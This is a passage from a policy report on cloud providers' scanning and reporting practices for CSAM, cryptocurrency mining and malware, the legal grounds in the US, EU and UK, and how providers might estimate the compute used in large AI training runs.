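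Companies use classifiers, which make more errors than hash matching, on fewer services. eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2* found that Apple used no tools to detect new abuse material. Microsoft used them on its Xbox gaming service but not on OneDrive, Outlook or Teams. Google used them on YouTube and its Gemini chatbot but not in Gmail. On Google Drive, it used them only for accounts it had already flagged as suspicious.

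Whether a provider scans a file can also depend on whether the user has shared it. Google told eSafety that it looked for exact copies of terrorist videos and images on YouTube and in shared content on the consumer version of Google Drive. This excludes unshared files and business accounts. Google may set different limits for CSAM, but its answer shows that one product can have different rules for private files, shared links and business customers.

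Business storage providers also report to NCMEC. Box, which sells online storage mainly to companies, sent 1,131 reports in 2025. A report can follow a complaint as well as a scan, so we can't tell from the total how much of its customers' storage Box examines.

Amazon's figures suggest that it does very little scanning itself on the infrastructure it rents out. Excluding the streaming service Twitch, which publishes its own figures, Amazon and its subsidiaries made 1,120,171 reports in 2025, all but 22,124 of them about AI training data. If Amazon Photos filed one report for each of its 21,437 images, only 687 remain for the rest of the business, including AWS. Amazon also confirmed and reported 595 items flagged by hotlines such as NCMEC, which leaves fewer than 100 that could have come from its own searches anywhere else.

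AWS handles CSAM on rented servers much as its abuse desk handles spam or attacks. A hotline finds a picture on a public website, traces it to AWS, and sends a notice. AWS customers resolved the problem without further intervention in 91% of such cases. Amazon also offers Thorn's scanning tool, Safer, through its online marketplace, so businesses that host other people's pictures can scan them themselves. The customer decides whether to buy the tool and what to run it on.

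Amazon does scan on one service for businesses, Bedrock, which lets customers build products on AI models that Amazon hosts. According to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, Bedrock automatically checks for known CSAM, rejects any match and reports it. This is a closer precedent for AI than a consumer photo service, because the customers are businesses and the provider looks for a forbidden use. But Amazon runs the software on Bedrock and receives the material in a form it can read, which is not the case when a customer rents machines to train a model.

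### Amazon's search of its own training data

Amazon also checks the pictures and videos it collects from the public web to train its own AI models. These checks led to 1,098,047 reports to NCMEC in 2025, according to Amazon's annual figures and a letter from Amazon (2026) to Senator Chuck Grassley. NCMEC puts the total at more than 1.1 million. The division responsible had made 30,759 reports in 2024.

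NCMEC could do almost nothing with these reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs its reporting system, told Bloomberg that they were "inactionable" and contained almost no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. According to NCMEC's annual report, they also contained no actionable information about offenders or victims. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University writes that a contact at NCMEC told her the reports did not include the file or its hash. Without either, NCMEC could not check whether a match was genuine.

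Amazon said that it lacked these details because of how it obtained the data. It also told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC about the problem when it set up the reporting channel in 2024. But Amazon had apparently not mentioned how loose its threshold was. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn in January 2026 that it had learned only the previous week that many of the matches were false.

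Amazon's staff later reviewed the matches and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. The other 1,093,671, or 99.6%, were false positives, which Amazon retracted. These retracted reports amount to about 5% of all the reports that NCMEC counted for 2025.

Amazon had chosen the loose threshold to avoid training on abuse material. A false match matters little for that purpose, because a developer with billions of pictures can spare a million harmless ones. It matters much more when the developer reports it as a suspected crime. Amazon used the same threshold for filtering and reporting, and left NCMEC to deal with the results.

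A high share of the software's flags were false positives, but it wrongly flagged only a small share of the items it scanned. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If that means two billion, it wrongly flagged about one innocent item in 1,800. False alarms outnumbered real finds because abuse material was so rare, and mining detectors had the same problem. A detector for very large training runs could have it too.

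The reports' lack of detail also misled the public. On NCMEC's form, Amazon had ticked the "Generative AI" box, which companies use for several purposes. Pfefferkorn found that journalists and a Senate press release had cited 380,000 of Amazon's reports from the first half of 2025 as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. According to Amazon, none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

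Amazon changed its procedure after Grassley opened an inquiry in April 2026. According to an August letter from NCMEC, summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), people at Amazon now review matches from the public web before reporting them, and the reports include the file and its web address. Amazon also found addresses for at least some of the confirmed material from 2025, so some of the information NCMEC had wanted was recoverable.

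Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also search their training data. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found and reported possible CSAM this way, and Anthropic said it had not reported any. McNulty described the reports from companies other than Amazon as very few but usable. NCMEC later gave Grassley figures that include more than 12,000 reports from training data other than Amazon's, which is more than McNulty's description suggests.

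All these companies checked data they had gathered for their own models, so they did not have to inspect customers' data. If the imaginary Tarn Labs copied the same web pages to its rented disks, Amazon's search would not cover them, and Tarn would have to scan the pictures itself.

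## What legal grounds do providers give for scanning?

A provider needs a legal basis to examine a customer's files or memory because that material belongs to the customer. Providers rely mainly on contracts in which the customer agrees not to use the service in certain ways and the provider keeps some right to check for violations. Statutes limit what the provider may do with anything it finds.

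### Forbidden uses and the right to investigate

Each large provider publishes an acceptable use policy, the part of its contract that lists forbidden uses. Microsoft's policy covers Azure and its other online services, which customers may not use "to spam or distribute malware" or "to mine cryptocurrency". The policy doesn't name CSAM, but it prohibits any unlawful use.

Google Cloud's acceptable use policy forbids illegal activity, including child sexual exploitation, and the distribution of viruses. Its main service terms separately ban cryptocurrency mining without "Google's prior written approval". A customer who breaks the acceptable use policy normally has 24 hours to correct the violation before Google suspends the service, but Google can suspend an unapproved miner immediately. The service terms also forbid customers to open extra accounts to avoid fees or evade quotas, which would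 cover much of what Charles Parks did.

AWS's acceptable use policy, last updated in July 2021, prohibits "any illegal or fraudulent activity", attacks on computers and networks, and content that promotes child sexual abuse. It does not mention cryptocurrency mining. A thief who mines in a stolen account breaks the policy, but a customer who mines at its own expense does not.

Amazon reserves the right to "investigate any suspected violation", without specifying what it may examine. Google's clause explicitly includes "reviewing Customer Applications, Customer Data, or Projects". Read literally, it applies only to violations of the acceptable use policy, so it would not cover a customer who pays for its machines and mines cryptocurrency without approval. But most mining in the cloud involves fraud or a break-in, which do violate the policy. Microsoft's policy allows it to suspend a service,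 usually after notice and only as far as necessary, but gives it no general right to inspect a customer's data.

Amazon and Google also expect some customers to police content themselves. A customer whose main business on Google Cloud is hosting other people's content must publish rules, accept complaints and remove forbidden material. Amazon may consider what a customer does to find and remove such material when deciding whether the customer has violated Amazon's policy. This fits how AWS handles CSAM on rented servers.

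None of the three policies limits the size of a training run. The closest is Microsoft's rule that customers generally may not use its hosted AI models to produce training data for a model that does much the same job as one of Microsoft's own AI services. The rule protects Microsoft's products from imitation and does not apply to rented chips. If the training was lawful, Tarn Labs could train as large a model as it could afford without breaking any of these policies, and its provider would have no suspected violation to investigate.

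Providers could change that by adding a ban, as Microsoft did for mining. Its ban took effect on 1 December 2022 but went unnoticed until a Microsoft forum post drew attention to it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft bans cryptocurrency mining on Azure without pre-approval* (2022). The post, quoted in BetaNews' *Microsoft slaps cryptomining ban on Azure users*, said the ban applied immediately to new licences and to existing ones on renewal. Customers could originally ask for written approval to mine, but the current policy no longer mentions that option.

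Amazon can change its terms even faster. Under the AWS customer agreement, it can post a revised version at any time, and customers accept the new terms by continuing to use the service. But a customer as large as Tarn would probably negotiate its own contract and could resist a clause it disliked.

A contract clause banning training above a certain size without written approval would resemble Google's clause on cryptocurrency mining. It would make an undeclared run a breach of contract and give the provider a reason to investigate. But providers had a commercial motive to ban mining, because miners often leave them with unpaid bills. A developer that trains a large model is one of their best customers, so the pressure for such a clause would probably have to come from governments or from the AI companies themselves.

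### Promises not to look

The same contracts also restrict what the provider can do with customers' content. AWS promises not to access or use content "except as necessary to maintain or provide the Services" or to comply with the law or a binding government order. It also promises not to disclose content to governments or anyone else, except to comply with the law or such an order.

AWS includes no separate exception for enforcing its acceptable use policy, and the customer agreement prevails if the two conflict. To read a customer's content during an investigation, Amazon would therefore have to argue that this was necessary to maintain or provide its services. That argument would be easy to make about malware attacking other customers, but much weaker for a training run that caused no trouble and whose owner paid on time.

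Google promises to use customer data only as allowed by its data processing addendum, a separate document that takes precedence over the rest of the contract. Lu quotes the addendum's permission to process data to "provide, secure, and monitor" Google's services, and considers Google less explicit than its rivals about its own access to customer data. The word "monitor" could be read broadly, but it applies to Google's services, so it fits a search for intruders better than a search for customers who are training a particular kind of model.

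Microsoft also gives its data protection addendum precedence over its other terms. According to Lu, the company denies its staff access to customer data by default, answers government requests only when they come through valid legal process, and says it builds no backdoors into its products.

These promises concern customer content, and providers keep more freedom over usage records. An older AWS agreement, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, treated the two separately and let Amazon process "Service Attributes", roughly its data on how a customer used the service, to investigate fraud, abuse or breaches of contract. A provider could add up Tarn's chip-hours without breaking these promises, but reading Tarn's training code from server memory would have to fall under one of the exceptions.

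### What US law allows

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main US statute on data held by online services. It treats looking at data very differently from disclosing it.

The Stored Communications Act makes it a crime to break into a service and obtain other people's stored communications, but exempts access that the provider authorises. A provider therefore does not commit this offence by scanning files on its own servers, even if the scan breaches its contract. The stricter Wiretap Act covers communications in transit, but has exceptions for consent and for interception that a provider needs to run or protect its service.

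The limits on disclosure are tighter. A company that offers communications, storage or computing to the public generally may not disclose the content it holds for customers. It also needs a legal exception to give a government their account and usage records. The protection for computing services extends to material created by processing what a customer sent. That wording could cover Tarn's model weights as well as its training text, although Congress did not have AI models in mind in 1986.

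Three exceptions matter most for existing scans:

- **Consent.** The customer can agree to the disclosure.
- **Protection of the provider.** A provider may disclose what it needs to in order to run its service or protect its own rights and property.
- **Reports to NCMEC.** A provider may disclose content and records to NCMEC in connection with a CSAM report.

Customer consent is a legal ground for security scans that customers buy or leave switched on. Google's miner scanner reports its findings to the customer, so Google has little disclosure to justify. Weiss (2023) reported that Google would reimburse customers up to $1 million for unauthorised mining if they enrolled in the premium tier of its security product. Those customers were paying Google to look for miners, and Google was confident enough in the search to offer the reimbursement. Premium customers now get the scanner by default,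 so their consent is less deliberate.

When a Google customer holds other people's data, those people have not agreed to anything with Google. Google's terms make the customer responsible for obtaining any consents Google needs to access and process the data. If a consent is missing, the customer is at fault, but Google still doesn't have the consent.

The protection exception suits fraud and attacks. The providers that Parks cheated had lost money and could give investigators the relevant records to protect their property. A provider could also share evidence of an attack launched from its machines, since attacks damage its network and its reputation with other networks. The exception would fit Tarn poorly, because Tarn's training run threatens neither the provider's property nor its service.

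CSAM needed its own exception because the Act's other exceptions cover it poorly. Users will not usually consent to being reported, and an illegal photograph on a server does not obviously threaten the provider's property. There is an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, but many matched pictures are old and give no sign of an immediate threat. Another exception lets providers tell the police about apparent evidence of a crime that they obtained inadvertently, but a provider that deliberately compares every upload with a list of hashes would struggle to argue that it found the evidence inadvertently.

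Providers also give business reasons for looking for CSAM. Lu describes a court that accepted Microsoft's explanation that abuse material on its services could seriously harm its image. That reason mattered because the court had to decide whether a company was searching for itself or for the government, a constitutional question separate from the Act.

If Tarn's provider told the US government that Tarn had used 3 × 10^25 operations, it would be disclosing a usage record rather than content, but it would still need an exception. Tarn's consent would be enough, and the provider could ask for it in the contract. The government could also demand the record through legal process. Without consent or legal process, no existing exception clearly fits. A proposed new exception for reports to the Commerce Department would fill that gap.

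The Act lets a provider give records to anyone outside government without needing an exception, although the provider's contract or other privacy laws may still forbid it. If AI companies agreed to limits on training and chose a private organisation to check compliance, the Act would not stop providers from sending that organisation records of chip-hours and power use. It would still protect the contents of customers' disks and memory.

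### The EU's temporary exemption for messages

The European Union's ePrivacy Directive requires communications services to keep messages confidential. It used to apply mainly to traditional telecoms companies. According to the EU rules reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law, a new definition brought online messaging services under the directive on 21 December 2020. From then on, companies that had been checking private messages for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) needed permission to continue.

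EU lawmakers granted a temporary exemption from the ePrivacy Directive in 2021 so that companies could scan for child sexual abuse material. It covered messaging, webmail and internet telephony, according to Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires*. The regulation suspended the directive's rules on the confidentiality of communications and on the handling of traffic data, which record who contacted whom and when. Companies could choose whether to scan. A later regulation extended the exemption to 3 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Applicability of the Derogation from ePrivacy Directive*.

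The European Parliament at first rejected the next extension, on 26 March 2026, as Digital Policy Alert records, and the exemption lapsed eight days later. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue their voluntary measures, according to apd.cat's *100% of providers lose legal protection to scan messages* (2026). The article also argues that general scanning of private messages is unlawful in the EU without a specific legal basis. The companies were evidently willing to accept some legal risk rather than stop scanning.

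The gap lasted almost four months. EU governments gave final approval to a new exemption on 23 July (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). It applies in December 2026 and runs until 3 April 2028. Negotiations on a permanent law are continuing, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

The new version excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) gives WhatsApp and Signal as examples. Parliament insisted on this limit even for child abuse, one of the least disputed reasons for scanning. Confidential computing protects Tarn from its provider in a similar way, and lawmakers who accepted the limit for messages may be reluctant to override it for AI training.

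The exemption is a narrow precedent because it covers messages between people, not files on a consumer drive or jobs on rented servers. For those, the main EU law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a legal basis for processing personal data. Companies that look for abuse commonly rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people affected. Google's European privacy policy lists preventing fraud, abuse and security problems among its legitimate interests. The GDPR's preamble also gives fraud prevention and network security as examples of legitimate interests.

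On rented machines, the customer usually decides why personal data is processed, and the provider acts on the customer's instructions. A malware scan the customer orders fits this arrangement, but a provider that scans for its own reasons needs its own legal basis. The GDPR would be a smaller obstacle to measuring Tarn's power use, which reveals little about any individual, than to reading Tarn's training text, which probably includes personal details of millions of people.

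### Abuse monitoring on hosted AI models

Cloud providers already inspect some AI customers' content under contract. These customers send prompts to a model that the provider runs, instead of renting chips to run their own. If Tarn used a hosted model to help write its training software, its prompts might describe the planned model in detail, and the provider's software would have to process those prompts to answer them.

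Microsoft reserves the right to run automated classifiers on its AI services to detect violations of its acceptable use policy and a separate code of conduct for AI. If it has a reasonable basis to believe a customer has violated either, it may limit the customer's access. Customers accept these terms as a condition of using the services.

According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation for its hosted OpenAI models, classifiers checked prompts and answers for harmful content, and another system looked for repeated or severe problems in a customer's use. Microsoft could store prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Authorised employees could review any that its systems flagged, so a false alarm could let them read a business's confidential text.

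Customers with sensitive data could apply for an exemption, known as modified abuse monitoring. If Microsoft approved, it stopped storing their prompts and answers for abuse monitoring, and its employees did not review them. To get this added privacy, customers first had to tell Microsoft what they were using the model for.

Amazon's 2025 documentation for Bedrock, by contrast, described abuse detection as fully automated, with no human access to customers' prompts or the models' answers. Google Cloud's current terms fall between the two. Google may log a customer's prompts if its automated tools find signs of abuse, but only to determine whether a violation has occurred.

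This is the best existing example of contract-based inspection of AI customers. Businesses accept it although no law requires it, and the forbidden uses include much more than a single crime. But, like Bedrock's check for CSAM, it covers only a service the provider runs, not the chips Tarn rents.

The exemption would also cause problems if providers copied it when monitoring for AI training. Microsoft grants it to customers with strong reasons for confidentiality. The largest AI developers have some of the strongest reasons, but they are also the customers that monitoring would most need to cover. A workable scheme might let them keep their content private but require them to share usage records.

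### How specific the grounds are

The legal grounds differ in what they let a provider look for. A contract can allow scanning for almost any use, while the two laws written specifically for CSAM cover only that material or closely related abuse.

| Scan | Ground | Does the ground name a specific harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Mining or malware scan that the customer enables | Customer's consent | Yes, the customer agrees to a product that looks for named threats |
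| Provider's own checks for mining | Contract, and protection of the provider's service and property | Google and Microsoft name mining in their contracts; US law refers only to the provider's interests |
| Provider's own checks for malware and attacks | Contract, and protection of the provider's service and property | The contracts name malware or attacks; US law refers only to the provider's interests |
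| Hash matching for CSAM on US services | Contract for the search, and a statutory permission for the report to NCMEC | Yes, child sexual abuse |
| Voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages in the EU | Temporary exemption until April 2028 | Yes, online child sexual abuse |
| Abuse monitoring on hosted AI models | Contract | Partly, through a broad list of forbidden uses |

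## What must providers report, and to whom?

A provider that finds abuse can often keep the discovery to itself or tell only the customer. The main exception is CSAM, which US law requires providers to report once they know about it. The EU and UK also have reporting duties for it. None of the three generally requires providers to search everything they host.

### The US reporting rule

In the US, section 2258A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), sets the reporting duty. It applies to companies that offer communications, storage or computing to the public, so it covers companies that rent out servers as well as social networks. A provider must report to NCMEC "as soon as reasonably possible" after gaining actual knowledge of facts that point to an apparent CSAM offence, even if it isn't certain that a crime took place. Reporting is optional if the facts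 suggest only that someone may be planning an offence.

The report must give the provider's contact details and the facts that triggered the duty to report. The law leaves almost everything that would help an investigator to the provider's "sole discretion", including the user's name and internet address, the time of the upload and the picture itself. A provider can therefore comply with the law by sending a report that the police cannot use.

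NCMEC must then make each report available to police in the United States or abroad. A December 2025 amendment, listed in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, clarifies that this includes any supplemental data in the report.

The U.S. Congress strengthened the rule in May 2024 with the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act. Providers must now also report child sex trafficking and online enticement (persuading a child to take part in sexual activity). They must preserve the contents of each report for a year, up from 90 days, along with accessible files that give context. They may keep this material longer if they do so to prevent child exploitation.

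The REPORT Act also raised the maximum fines. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can now be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure to report and $1 million for each later one. The limits for smaller providers are $600,000 and $850,000. These fines apply only to a provider that "knowingly and willfully" fails to report.

Providers face no similar fine for a vague or mistaken report, and the law protects them from most lawsuits over their reports. A provider that is unsure about a picture therefore has good reason to report it.

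### A duty to report without a duty to search

Section 2258A does not require a provider to monitor its customers or their communications, or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for offences. The duty to report begins only when the provider knows of an apparent offence.

Suppose two storage companies each hold 1,000 pictures that are on NCMEC's list. One checks every upload, finds 900 of them and reports them all, as the law requires. The other never checks, so it has nothing to report and breaks no law. The government could have fined the first company if it had not reported the pictures it found, but it could not fine the second for failing to look.

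Companies can still learn of abuse without searching for it, for example from a user's complaint or a hotline, which is how AWS learns of most of the CSAM on its rented servers. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to NCMEC, but just over 300 submitted reports in 2025. Some of the others may have had nothing to find and some may not have looked, but NCMEC's figures don't distinguish between them.

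A duty to report can have a large effect even without a duty to search. According to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call*, reports of child sex trafficking rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024, when the REPORT Act had only just passed, to 62,891 in the first half of 2025. NCMEC attributes the jump to the Act. Companies presumably knew about some such cases before the Act and did not report them, but they may also have started to look harder or to report doubtful cases to avoid a fine.

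For AI training, the effect of a reporting duty would depend heavily on which fact triggers it. Suppose Congress copied the CSAM wording and required providers to report any training run above 10^25 operations. The cloud provider for Tarn Labs, the imaginary AI developer, knows from the bills it sends that Tarn could have carried out up to 3 × 10^25 operations. It doesn't know whether Tarn used that capacity for one training run, and if the law had a no-search clause, it wouldn't have to find out.

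Congress could instead require a report on any customer that uses more than a certain number of chip-hours. Tarn's provider already counts chip-hours to prepare the bill, so it could comply without searching for anything. But it would also have to report customers who used that many for weather forecasting or running finished models.

### Reporting in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, imposes a broader duty. Under Article 18, hosting providers, including cloud services that store customers' data, must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities if they learn of information that makes them suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. They must hand over all the relevant information they have, whereas US providers can choose how much detail to include in their reports.

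Article 18 covers child sexual abuse, terrorism, human trafficking and other crimes that endanger people. It doesn't cover most fraud and wouldn't cover Tarn's training run, because training a large model is not a crime.

The Digital Services Act does not require providers to search either. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general obligation on providers to monitor what they store or look for signs of illegal activity. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate law that would let authorities order particular services to detect child sexual abuse. EU governments dropped compulsory detection from their negotiating position in November 2025.

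### Reporting and hash matching in the UK

The UK comes closest to requiring a search. Its Online Safety Act covers "user-to-user" services, where one user can come across content that another has uploaded or shared. Since 7 April 2026, these services have had to report any child sexual exploitation and abuse they detect to the National Crime Agency (NCA), unless they already report it to an equivalent body abroad, according to *Duty to report child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content* by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. A US company that already reports a case to NCMEC should therefore not have to report it to the NCA as well. Foreign companies have to report only content linked to the UK.

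A separate part of the Act requires services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and Ofcom's codes of practice describe how. Ofcom's *File-storage and file-sharing* (2025) explains that the codes recommend perceptual hash matching for file-storage services at high risk of hosting CSAM images. Ofcom normally expects any file-storage service that accepts images or videos to rate itself high risk, and a provider that rates itself lower must record strong reasons.

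The recommendation covers only content that users communicate publicly, so it would not apply to private photo backups. A service can choose other measures if they meet the Act's requirements. But Ofcom can fine a company that fails to meet those requirements up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so many services will treat the recommendation as a rule.

Ofcom has already put pressure on smaller services to address the risk of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), opening an enforcement programme on file-storage and file-sharing services in March 2025. It later noticed that two services under investigation were redirecting users to another, Pixeldrain. Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services* reports that Pixeldrain did not at first take appropriate measures, but reassessed its risks and introduced hash matching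 after Ofcom intervened.

The UK government now wants the codes to go further. On 16 November 2026, it laid before Parliament four amended codes and a new one on "proactive technologies". According to *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), by the minister responsible for online safety, the codes recommend that relevant services look for previously unidentified CSAM and use hash matching to detect terrorist material. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the changes take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the codes, so they cannot apply before January 2027. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technologies against more kinds of harm.

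These rules would probably not apply to Tarn's rented machines. The Act places its duties on whoever controls access to a service where users share content. If Tarn ran a photo-sharing site on rented servers, Tarn, not the cloud provider, would have to comply. A private training cluster has no users sharing content.

### Mining, malware and cyber incidents

No general law in the US, EU or UK appears to require a cloud provider to tell an authority that a customer is mining cryptocurrency or running malware. Under US federal law, hiding someone else's serious crime can be an offence, but staying silent about it is not. The reporting systems built for CSAM don't take such cases either. The UK's National Crime Agency tells companies to use its portal for child abuse and "no other crime type".

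Cyber-incident rules require companies to report to governments, but mostly about attacks and failures that seriously affect their own services. Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, a cloud provider must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The detailed EU rules count an incident as significant if, for example, it makes a cloud service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. One small cryptocurrency miner on a customer's server would fall far short of that threshold.

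The United States has a similar law for critical infrastructure, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It provides for companies to report to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours of a serious incident and within 24 hours of a ransom payment. CISA's rules determine which companies and incidents the law covers. The law was designed for reporting attacks on these companies, not their customers' activities.

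The table applies these rules to four cases.

| What the provider discovers | Must it tell an authority? |
|---|---|
| Tarn breaks its contract by mining on machines it pays for | No general duty |
| A thief mines cryptocurrency in Tarn's account | Usually not, though Tarn may have duties of its own if the thief reached personal data |
| A customer uses rented servers to attack a hospital's computers | Probably in the EU, because patients could be in danger; no general duty in the US |
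| An intruder breaks into the provider's own systems | Often, if the incident is serious enough |

Scans for cryptocurrency mining are therefore a precedent for inspecting what customers run, but not for reporting it to a government. If a provider had to report Tarn's training run, CSAM reporting would be the closest existing model.

### How useful the reports are

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. Five companies made more than 75% of the company reports. A reporting duty can therefore apply to thousands of companies while a few make most of the reports. The same would probably be true of a duty to report AI training, because few providers can supply enough chips for the largest runs.

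NCMEC sorts reports by how much they would help the police. A "referral" contains enough information to act on, usually the user's details, the images and a possible location. An "informational" report contains too little, or concerns a widely shared picture that companies have already reported many times. In 2025, NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports, so about four in five were referrals. The total exceeds the 21.3 million reports it received, so NCMEC must have counted some reports more than once or included some from earlier years.

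That is an upper limit on how many reports were useful, because a report can contain enough information for an investigation and still not lead to one. For example, just over half of the reports sent to Germany in 2024 were relevant under its criminal law. In 2025, NCMEC marked about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

Duplicate files add to the work. Of the 29.4 million images that companies attached to their reports in 2025, only 48% were unique, and for videos the share was 28%. NCMEC uses hash matching on incoming files so that its staff don't have to look at the same image repeatedly.

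NCMEC also names companies whose reports are especially short on detail. Its 2025 list has 12 companies that each sent at least 100 reports, most of which gave too little information to work out where the offence took place. They included Zoom, the storage company Box, Elon Musk's xAI, and Amazon's AI division, whose reports concerned training data. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to technology companies about the quality of their reports (The Washington Times, 2026). In early 2026, NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon's AI division, xAI and the dating service Grindr. The law still left the details to the companies' discretion, so at least some of them could have sent better reports earlier.

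### An attempt to extend the model to drugs

The *Cooper Davis and Devin Norring Act* (2025), a bill now before the U.S. Congress, would apply much of the CSAM model to drug crime. Senator Roger Marshall introduced it in July 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It is named after two young people who died after taking pills containing fentanyl. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Bipartisan Colleagues Take Aim at Social Media Drug Trafficking*, the sponsors argue that more data from companies would help the police combat online drug sales.

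The bill would require providers to report, within 60 days, known crimes involving making or selling fentanyl, methamphetamine, counterfeit drugs, and prescription painkillers or stimulants sold without authority. As with CSAM, the duty would depend on actual knowledge, and providers would not have to monitor customers or search for offences. They also would not have to decrypt anything. A provider could not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding knowledge of a crime, but choosing not to investigate further would not by itself prove that it knew.

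Some of the changes address weaknesses in CSAM reporting. A provider would have to include the user's name, address and account details where applicable and reasonably available. Knowingly leaving them out, or submitting false information, could cost it $50,000 to $100,000. The provider would also have to say whether a person or an automated system found the evidence. The Attorney General would publish yearly figures on how many reports lacked useful information and how many led to convictions.

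Other differences make the bill more intrusive. Reports would go to the Attorney General without an independent body like NCMEC reviewing them first. Drug crimes are also harder to recognise than known CSAM. A CSAM image is illegal in itself, and analysts can add its hash to a list. A message offering "blues" for sale might refer to counterfeit pills, records or jeans, and someone who writes about taking drugs may be joking or asking for help.

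Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to an earlier version of the bill for a similar reason. He warned that its vague requirements and criminal penalties would lead companies to report innocent, legally protected speech, according to The Verge Today's *A bill requiring tech platforms to report suspected drug activity*. The 2025 bill reduces this danger by requiring reports only when the facts establish a crime. But a company could still report on a "reasonable belief", and a cautious one would probably report too much, since it would face a fine of up to $190,000 for knowingly failing to make a required report, or up to $380,000 for a repeat failure.

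The earlier version passed the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 but never became law. The Senate sent the new bill to the same committee on the day Marshall introduced it, and Congress Docket's *Cooper Davis and Devin Norring Act* (2025) lists no action since. Congress extended the reporting duty to other crimes against children in 2024 but has not yet extended it to drugs, even though fentanyl kills tens of thousands of Americans a year.

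## How would a provider recognise a large training run?

A law that required providers to report large training runs would have to define "large". Researchers and lawmakers usually define it by the total number of calculations in a run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Google's scanner can recognise a mining program by its code, but developers use much the same software to train small models and large ones. A provider would therefore have to measure a job's size as well as identify its type.

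### Counting operations

Four numbers give the total:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' maximum speed that a job achieves on average. It is well below 100% in large training runs, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose a developer uses 29,000 chips for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and utilisation is 40%:

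29,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 10^26

A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. A provider trying to apply such a threshold knows some of the four numbers much better than others.

| Number | What the provider knows |
|---|---|
| Chips | The exact number rented, from the bill |
| Seconds | How long the customer had the chips, from the bill, but not how much of that time went into one run |
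| Operations per second | The maximum for that model of chip, which depends on the numerical precision the customer uses |
| Utilisation | Nothing from the bill, so the provider must assume a figure or estimate it from hardware readings |

A provider's estimate of how much computation a training run used can change by a factor of two depending on the numerical precision. NVIDIA's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, and the customer pays the same either way.

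Utilisation matters just as much near a threshold. Tarn Labs, the imaginary developer with 4,000 chips for 90 days, could perform at most 3.1 × 10^25 operations at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation it would perform 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25, but at 30% it would perform 9.3 × 10^24, which is below it.

Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical estimate, based on the hardware rented and an assumed utilisation, from an empirical one, based on measurements. Theoretical estimates easily go wrong, as their own example shows. They say a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. At a peak of 10^15 operations a second each, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26, and about 38,000 would be enough. A provider that used 60,000 chips as its cut-off would overlook a customer who could reach 10^26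 operations with 40,000.

The provider can narrow the range empirically by multiplying each chip's maximum speed by how busy its cores were, or by estimating the work from power use. Power doesn't rise in proportion to work, so the provider would have to calibrate the power-based estimate for each type of chip. The H100 also has counters that track operations directly, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them weak evidence against a determined evader, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging. The paper cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant meters, and another four years to get them into wide enough use.

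Even perfect metering would show only how much computing a customer used in total, not how much went into any one training run. Heim and colleagues want providers to record how fast a customer can compute as well as the total. A customer that moves between providers might never reach the threshold at any of them, but each provider would see that the customer had rented a cluster fast enough to reach it.

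Providers could start more simply by adding up each customer's chip-hours and setting warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes this proposal to Janet Egan and Lennart Heim.

### Asking the customer, then checking

In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed a procedure for finding out what a customer did with its chip-hours:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed.
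2. It runs or simulates known jobs on each configuration and collects the usage records.
3. It uses these labelled examples to set thresholds or to train a classifier.
4. When a customer wants one of the listed configurations, the provider verifies the customer's identity and asks what the machines are for.
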